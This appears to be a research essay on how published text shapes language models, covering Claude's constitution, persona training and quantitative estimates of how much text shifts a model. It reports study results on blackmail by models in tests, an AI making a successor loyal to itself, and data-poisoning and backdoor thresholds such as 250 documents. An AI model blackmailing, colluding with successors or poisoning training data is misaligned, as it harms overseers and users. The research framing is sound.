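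Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say they wrote *Claude's Constitution* with Claude as its primary audience. They mostly explain their reasons instead of listing rules, because they think even narrow training can change a model's broader character. For example, if Anthropic trained Claude to always recommend professional help with emotional problems, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

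*Claude's new constitution* says that Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training. Claude generates documents that help later models learn the constitution, conversations where it might be relevant, answers that follow it, and rankings of possible answers. A short text can therefore produce a large amount of training data. Anthropic also treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says that any other training should be consistent with it. Anthropic, which employs Askell and Carlsmith, thus designs post-training to strengthen their influence, whereas post-training might erase an outside author's.

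There is direct evidence that the model was trained on the text. Willison describes how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that Anthropic had not yet published. The document wasn't in the system prompt, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used it in training.

Anthropic has also measured whether training changes behaviour, which recitation alone doesn't show. In the experiments behind *Teaching Claude why*, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail in a test from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. The trained models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, so they had not fully taken on the persona.

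In another experiment, Claude wrote answers to people facing ethical dilemmas, then rewrote each answer with the relevant section of the constitution in its prompt as a guide. A model trained on the rewritten answers misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% for a model trained on the first drafts.

### Whether the wording matters

These experiments compare training on constitutional material with training without it. They show that Anthropic's decision to use the material mattered, but not that Claude would behave differently if somebody else had written the constitution. Testing that would require training similar models on different documents.

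In a small-scale experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two documents that explain the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explanation was that the preferred cheeses are affordable, and the other was that they are American. For each explanation, the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on synthetic documents about it, then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about cheese. The model trained on the first explanation then preferred affordable art and transport, while the other took more pro-American political positions. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must have come from the explanations.

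Li and colleagues also compared three documents built on the same five rules. A Qwen2.5 model trained on the bare rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding detailed sub-rules reduced this to 12%, and adding explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%. How an author writes a constitution can therefore affect the model, at least in tests like these.

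Later training can undo the effect of those choices, though. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a charter for assigning crews to trading ships and trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about it. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 examples in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones in which the cheapest crew was chosen over the charter's, that figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before.

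Baines and colleagues trained most of their models only once, and an invented shipping charter is much simpler than Claude's constitution. They also cite work by OpenAI researchers in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear during reasoning training. The effect Anthropic found may have lasted because later training reinforced the behavior the constitution describes. If so, an author's influence on a model depends on the developer's later training, even when the developer has chosen that author's text.

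OpenAI uses a comparable document, its Model Spec, in post-training. *Model Spec Midtraining* associates the Model Spec more with clear rules and Claude's constitution more with values and judgement. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an audit of both companies' models, divides OpenAI's document into 197 testable statements and Anthropic's into 205. Such an audit can measure how closely a model's behaviour matches a document, but a model might follow many of the statements without having been trained on that document.

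### Readers who build models

An essayist can also influence a model by giving an idea to the people who train it. Tice and colleagues trained models on text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. They say that writings by Turner, Carlsmith, Janus and the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist heavily influenced their interest in the subject and several aspects of their experiments, and that "This paper would not have materialised without these essays." Silverbook supplied both an idea and training text, in the form of stories that they tested.

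The essays could influence training through researchers who had read them, even without being in the training data. The main web dataset dates from 2024, so it can't have included Turner's 2025 essay on self-fulfilling misalignment. But researchers who had read the essay added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents to a model's training. If the essay were 10,000 tokens long, that would be 550,000 times its length.

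One example is a 49-word passage from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, in which an AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. Claude Opus 4.5 turned this passage into the test question about designing a successor. If that question received the average number of synthetic documents, the passage led to about 2 million tokens of text in which an AI makes the good choice, roughly 30,000 times the passage's length.

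A researcher can pick out one essay and generate training text based on its ideas, so the essay's influence isn't diluted by millions of other pages. The researcher also decides how much text to generate and when to use it in training. But the model doesn't learn the essayist's prose, and may not learn the essayist's opinions either. For example, Tice and colleagues took a hypothesis from Turner's essay and tested it in both directions.

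The usual measurements can't detect this influence. Membership inference would correctly show that the essay wasn't in the training data, and an influence function would trace the model's answers to the synthetic documents. Measuring the essay's effect would require knowing what the same researchers would have done if they hadn't read it. They might have got the idea from another essay or a colleague. The four essayists also overlap, as Ann and Ben did, so removing any one of them might have changed nothing.

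An acknowledgement is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between an essay and an experiment, but researchers can misremember where an idea came from, and they tend to give credit generously. Acknowledgements also leave out essays that researchers read and rejected, so a collection of acknowledgements would make this kind of influence look more common than it is. Dated notes would help, especially if they showed that a design decision changed after someone read a particular essay.

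### Shaping a model or persuading a developer

A sceptic could object that these cases answer a different question. People who publish in the hope of shaping a model want to know what their text does when it enters a corpus. The Askell and Turner cases show what happens when an author persuades the people who build the model, and it was already clear that developers can shape their own models.

The objection doesn't apply to the novelists. They didn't persuade anyone to train on their work, but the researchers bought their books, and the writing changed how the models wrote. An author could also fine-tune a model on their own work for $33. That would shape the model, though perhaps nobody else would use it, whereas a developer such as Anthropic has millions of users.

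For Askell and Turner, the answer depends on which counterfactual effect a claim refers to. The objection is right about the effect of Turner's own words in the corpus, since his essay wasn't there. But if the claim is about the effect of his publishing the essay at all, it should include persuading a reader, since that is one way writing has effects. There is also no sharp line between shaping a model and being chosen by a developer, because developers also choose which ordinary web pages to keep and repeat.

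But including persuasion also means asking what the developer would have done otherwise. Anthropic wanted a constitution and would presumably have asked someone else to write one if Askell had been unavailable. Her individual effect is the difference between the actual Claude and a Claude trained on that other person's constitution. That difference may be much smaller than the fall in blackmail from 65% to 19%.

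## Estimating the effort that would make a difference

Authors whom no developer singles out have to rely on ordinary crawling to get their writing into training data. They can still estimate how much they would have to publish to affect a model by finding an experiment in which some amount of text had an effect and working back from that amount.

1. Choose one kind of influence, and the observation that would show it. Teaching a model a new term takes far less text than changing its politics.
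2. Estimate the share of pages that will survive collection and filtering. For the blog in the running example, this was 48%.
3. Multiply by the number of passes the developer makes over the source. At Dolma 3's average of 0.55 passes, each page the author writes gets about 0.26 readings. If every page were in the top 5% for its topic, each would get about 3.4.
4. Find the closest experiment and divide the number of readings it needed by the result of step 3. Do this once on the assumption that the number of readings matters, and again on the assumption that the share of the corpus matters.
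5. Allow for pages that disagree with the author, and for post-training.
6. Give the answer as a range.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

pages to write = readings needed ÷ (share that survives × passes).

Graf and colleagues make a similar calculation for an attacker who comments on other people's websites. If each comment has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, getting 250 into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts.

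Step 5 lowers the effect the author can hope for, to allow for post-training, and writing more may not restore it. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, planting a hundred times as much text raised the shift that remained after instruction tuning from 2.3 points to only 2.6.

### The size of a corpus and of an author

Fifteen trillion training tokens is still a realistic round figure. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for a model whose latest data come from March 2026, and the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with the other tokenizers compared in the report. Llama 3 used 15 trillion and Olmo 3 up to 5.9 trillion.

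The table compares some bodies of text with a corpus of that size, at 1.3 tokens per word.

| Text | Tokens | Parts per million of 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One book of 100,000 words | 130,000 | 0.009 |
| Simon Willison's blog, as counted in C4 | 190,000 | 0.013 |
| The running author's million words | 1.3 million | 0.087 |
| 0.001% of the corpus, or about 1,150 such books | 150 million | 10 |
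| 5,000 novels of 80,000 words (assumed length) | 520 million | 35 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks in Dolma 3 | 3.7 billion | 250 |
| 1% of the corpus, or about 1.15 million such books | 150 billion | 10,000 |

Five thousand novels would therefore be 0.0035% of the corpus. The assumed length per novel may be too short, since the 5,219 novels that Tice and colleagues tested had 881 million tokens in total. Even that many tokens would be less than 0.006% of the corpus.

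Research corpora are usually much smaller, so any one source looks more important. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, 3.62 billion tokens of Wikipedia made up 6% of the data mix. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the same text would make up 0.024%.

### Count or share

The 520,000 planted tokens that shifted Graf and colleagues' largest model by 11.2 points, before instruction tuning, are less than half of the running author's output. That model trained on 52 billion tokens in all, so the same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would take 15 trillion ÷ 52 billion ≈ 290 times as much text. After losses in collection and filtering, the author's effort would be:

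| | If the count matters | If the share matters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model must read | 520,000 | 150 million |
| Words to write, at average weight | 1.5 million | 440 million |
| Time at 1,000 words a day | 4 years | 1,200 years |
| Words to write, if every page is in the top 5% | 120,000 | 34 million |
| Time at 1,000 words a day | 4 months | 94 years |

The best evidence that the number of documents matters, rather than their share of the corpus, is the backdoor of Souly and colleagues, which took 250 documents whatever the size of the corpus. Other experiments suggest that the share matters more. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each. On nearly every test, a model with 8 billion weights memorised less from the same number of copies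 in the larger corpus.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, found the same with the Heritage Pie, an invented Argentine dessert containing pheasant, okra and papaya. They trained models with 160 million weights on web text mixed with documents about the pie. They compared each model's loss on the original description with its loss on 1,000 versions with other countries and ingredients. In a corpus of 100 million tokens, 256 documents were enough to produce a statistically significant difference. The effect weakened as the corpus grew to a billion tokens.

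*How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) reports that the best number of times to insert a fact grows faster than the corpus does. Retention collapsed when the researchers inserted facts too often, so this number is an upper limit on useful repetition. An author is more interested in the smallest number of repetitions that would make a difference.

All three experiments enlarged the corpus without enlarging the model, whereas developers often enlarge both. Wei and colleagues' larger models memorised texts from fewer copies, and so did Cui and colleagues' for up to 256 documents. The threshold formula from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, in which the frequency a fact needs is proportional to 1 ÷ M^1.152 for a model with M weights, suggests how the two changes combine, since

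readings needed = threshold frequency × size of the corpus.

If only the corpus grows tenfold, a fact needs ten times as many readings, so its required share of the corpus stays the same. If the model grows tenfold as well, the fact needs 10 ÷ 10^1.152 ≈ 0.7 times as many readings, so the required count stays roughly the same. Graf and colleagues used 40 training tokens per weight. At that ratio, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have 375 billion weights. For facts, the count is probably the better guide for a very large model, and the share for a small model trained on the same corpus.

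This reasoning is much weaker for opinions, because the text that opposes them usually grows with the corpus.

### Estimates for each kind of influence

By most of Chang and colleagues' estimates, it takes 90 to 760 billion tokens of further training for a model to forget what it gained from reading a reworded fact. To keep the gaps between readings shorter than that in a 15-trillion-token training run, the model would have to read a rare fact 20 to 170 times. Lu and Zhang's small models learned most facts over a similar range, from about 10 to 100 exposures. At average weight, 20 to 170 readings take about 75 to 630 mentions on different pages. At 100 words each, those mentions total about 8,000 to 63,000 words, which a regular blogger could fit into a few years of posts on other subjects. If every page were in the top 5% for its topic, 6 to 50 mentions might be enough.

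The upper end of the range is safer because text used early in training may have little effect on the finished model. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the model had not memorised them by the end.

Post-training is less of a problem for facts. Cui and colleagues continued training OLMo 7B on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie, then tuned the model on trivia questions. It still named the right country and ingredients 76.5% of the time. But the documents made up at least 0.5% of that short run, so the result is little help in estimating how few would be enough.

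**Verbatim recall.** In the 100-billion-token corpus, Wei and colleagues' larger model began to reproduce Wikipedia passages exactly at 16 copies, although its loss had already changed at four. If what matters is a passage's share of the corpus, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would need 2,400 copies. Deduplication and the cap on passes keep a single essay from reaching that number, so an author's best chance is a short passage that many other people quote. Fame seems to add little beyond the extra copies, since the models memorised passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well.

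No experiment has measured how many explanations a model must be trained on to learn a newly coined term. The figure for a rare fact is best treated as a minimum, especially if the author wants the model to bring the term up unasked.

**An opinion on a contested subject.** The figure of 520,000 tokens applies only where the model's training data contains little text that competes with the author's. Suppose instead that the author has written a tenth of the 13 million tokens on a narrow subject, and that the rest takes the opposite view. The author would have to produce nine times their present lifetime output just to match the opposing text, and Churina and colleagues' results suggest that even an equal amount might not lead the model to give the author's view in most answers.

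**Persona.** Tice and colleagues used about 500 million tokens of documents when they added them late in training. When they added them throughout training, the documents made up 1% of all tokens, which would be 150 billion tokens in a 15-trillion-token corpus.

| Influence | What the model must read | What somebody must write, at average weight | Closest evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
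| Recall of a short passage | 16 to 2,400 copies | The passage, on 60 to 9,000 pages, mostly other people's | Wei and colleagues | Fairly high that one copy is too few; low for the number |
| A rare fact | 20 to 170 readings | 75 to 630 mentions, or 8,000 to 63,000 words | Chang and colleagues on forgetting; Lu and Zhang | Moderate, perhaps within a factor of ten |
| A coined concept | At least as much as for a fact | At least 75 to 630 varied explanations | Inferred from facts | Low |
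| An opinion on a contested subject | 520,000 to 150 million tokens, and more if most text disagrees | 1.5 to 440 million words | Graf and colleagues; Churina and colleagues | Low for the amount; moderate that post-training removes much of the effect |
| Persona | 500 million to 150 billion tokens | 1.5 to 440 billion words | Tice and colleagues | Low for the amount; high that one person's ordinary writing falls short |

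The ranges leave out some of the uncertainty because they assume Dolma 3's filters and average weight, and another developer might discard the whole blog or repeat all of it. For an opinion, though, the choice between count and share matters most, because it changes the answer 290-fold.

### A randomised publication test

An author could replace some of this guesswork with an experiment like one already run on human readers. In *Science is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley tested whether the encyclopaedia influences scientific papers. According to MIT CSAIL, Thompson's laboratory, they wrote new chemistry articles and used a randomised design modelled on a drug trial. Science News' *Wikipedia has become a science reference source* reports that later papers became slightly more like the articles the researchers put online, but not more like those they held back. A general rise in interest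 in the topics therefore can't explain the change.

To test a language model, the author would invent 40 harmless concepts, publish 20 of them and keep the rest private.

1. Write a definition for each concept, with one arbitrary detail drawn at random from ten options. For example, a "dellimer" might be a spare key that somebody keeps for a neighbour, always on a green ribbon, where the colour is the random detail. The author should say openly that the words are invented, and avoid medicine, real people and anything else where a reader might come to harm.
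2. Search the web for each word and replace any that already has a meaning. Try the questions on an open model that runs on the author's own computer, because a chatbot company might train on the conversation.
3. Choose 20 of the 40 with a random number generator.
4. Before publishing anything, register the full list, the draw, the questions, the marking rules and the first model to be tested. The registration must stay private until the test is over, or crawlers will collect the withheld concepts from it.
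5. Publish the 20 chosen concepts, explained in different words on many pages.
6. Wait for a model whose training data run well past the publication dates. This may take less than a year, since the report on Motif 3 appeared five months after its latest data.
7. With web search and memory off, ask the model about all 40 concepts, each in a new conversation. Graders who haven't seen the draw mark an answer as correct only if it includes the random detail.

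Because the published concepts are drawn at random, they can be easier to guess than the unpublished ones only by chance. Other people's pages about a concept would spoil the kind of proof that Zhang and colleagues want, but they aren't a problem here because they are part of the effect of publishing.

The author should aim for about 40 readings of each concept. By the earlier estimates, that takes about 150 mentions per concept if its pages get average weight, or 12 if every page is in the top 5%. At 100 words a mention, 20 concepts would take between 24,000 and 300,000 words. The running author could reach the higher figure with three short mentions in each of 1,000 posts.

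### What the test could detect

If the model knows none of the withheld concepts, it would have to know at least five of the published ones. With five correct answers in all, the probability that every one of them falls in the published half by chance is

C(20, 5) ÷ C(40, 5) ≈ 2.4%,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With four, it's 5.3%, just above the usual 5% limit. The table gives the score on published concepts that a model would need for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

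| Concepts, half of them published | Score on withheld concepts | Score needed on published concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | About 0% | 32% |
| 40 | 10%, from guessing | 48% |
| 130 | About 0% | 10% |
| 400, from ten authors with 40 each | About 0% | 3.4% |

A test with 40 concepts can therefore detect only a large effect. If the model had learned a fifth of the published concepts, the test would miss the effect 63% of the time. Asking more questions about each concept makes the marking more reliable but doesn't add concepts. Testing several models doesn't add any either, because they may all have trained on the same pages. Recruiting other authors is a better way to add concepts, as long as each author makes a separate draw.

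With several authors, the test could also show how often a concept must be repeated for a model to learn it. Wei and colleagues inserted a randomly chosen number of copies of each text, from none to 256. Authors could choose at random whether to mention a concept 10, 50 or 150 times. If the number of correct answers rose with the number of mentions, the results would provide a threshold for a real commercial model, which the estimates above lack.

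Opinions would be much harder to test this way. An author could list 40 minor views they sincerely hold and write about a random half. But detecting a shift of 2.3 points, like the one in Graf and colleagues' model after tuning, takes thousands of independent questions, and no author has that many opinions to withhold.
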